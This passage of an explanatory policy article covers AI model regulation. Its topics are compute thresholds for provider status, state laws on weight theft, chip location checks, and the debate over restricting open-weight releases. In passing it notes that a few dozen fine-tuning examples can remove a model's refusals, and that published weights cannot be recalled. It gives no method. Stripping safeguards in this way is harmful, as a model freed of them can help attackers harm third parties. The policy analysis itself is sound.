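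Under this test, people who quantize or fine-tune a model at home are almost never providers. Meta trained the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Someone modifying it would have to use more than a third of that, or 2.1 × 10²⁴, to count as a provider. Fine-tuning it on 9,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁸, roughly a millionth of the threshold, and quantization normally involves no training at all. Thousands of hobbyists therefore avoid paperwork, but so does someone who removes a model's refusals with a few dozen examples. That person might still break other laws, depending on how they use or offer the model.

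State laws in the United States on weight theft focus mainly on prevention and reporting by developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Large developers must publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft. They must also report unauthorized access to or removal of weights, but only if it leads to death or injury.

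The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 was broader. It listed the theft of weights as a reportable incident if there was evidence that the theft raised the risk of serious harm. The governor then negotiated amendments to bring the law closer to California's. Older laws on computer intrusion and trade secrets still apply to thieves, regardless of the stolen file's size or format.

### Checking where chips are

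Export controls work only if the authorities can find out where chips end up. The November 2026 rule relies on records and customer checks. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in the same month that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

A chip could also help to prove its own location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so

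distance ≤ speed of light × delay / 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. The true distance is usually shorter, because signals in optical fiber travel about a third more slowly than light in a vacuum. Using several servers in different places can narrow down the area.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require such location checks on exported advanced chips. NVIDIA has developed location-checking software that its customers can choose to install. But these checks cannot identify the model a chip is running or the person using it from another country. The checks also would not cover the older GPUs, gaming cards and home computers on which people run smaller quantized models.

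### The dispute over open weights

The American and Chinese governments were both considering new restrictions in the summer of 2026. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying American models through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible, including a place on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Moonshot was about to publish the weights of Kimi K3, which some rankings placed among the world's three best models. Uren describes these plans and also cites reports that Beijing was considering limits on exporting new open-weight models.

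Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, and Chinese export limits could stop future releases, but neither would ban the use of open weights or affect files that people had already downloaded. It is unclear how much of the models' quality comes from distillation. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance.

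People who want to restrict releases can point out that nobody can reverse a release once the weights are published. Anthropic could withdraw Fable, repair its safeguards and bring it back, but Z.AI could not do this with GLM-5.2. Hardware controls will not catch a copy that uses 1% of the licensing threshold. Even a short delay could be valuable. The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the closed ones. Software companies could use those months to fix the security flaws that the newest models can find, before everyone else can look for them.

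Their case is weaker if only one country restricts its developers. An American ban would not stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, and Americans could download them through BitTorrent if websites refused to host them. A restriction would have to cover the strongest developers in both countries, and each government would have to trust the other to enforce it. Each country has its own reasons to act. Uren expects the Chinese government to become uneasy about its companies giving the public powerful models with easily removed safeguards.

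Supporters of controls on large compute argue that chips are easier to count than files. A company can't train a frontier model in secret on gaming cards, and training the next model takes thousands of advanced chips even if the last one is free to download. Large compute also matters after training, because big clusters serve many users far more cheaply than small machines. A government that restricts big clusters can therefore slow both the development of new models and their cheap use on a large scale. Khawam also argues that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only if they are applied at the right points.

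Compute controls do little to prevent harm that requires only one copy of a model. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack may need only one server for a few days, and quantization reduces the cost of that server. Compute controls are better suited to holding back a rival state's AI industry than to stopping individuals from misusing an existing model. They also become less effective if developers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations.

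Hugging Face's experience is the best example for the companies that oppose bans on open weights, more than 70 of which signed the July 2026 letter. An attacker can use a model without safeguards, so a defender who has to rely on a closed service may be at a disadvantage during an attack. A hosted model can also become unavailable overnight for reasons unrelated to the customer, as happened to Anthropic's customers a month earlier. Local copies let hospitals, banks and governments keep their data to themselves. BIS accepted several of these benefits in 2025, when it exempted published weights.

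However, Hugging Face needed a model that would examine attack code and run on its own servers, which does not require letting everyone download it. A developer could license the weights to vetted defenders or give them a hosted version with fewer restrictions. The roughly 100 organizations that regained Mythos early had access of this kind. But vetting takes time, and a company under attack may not yet be approved. Mistral also gave its model only to selected customers, and an employee of one customer made it public.
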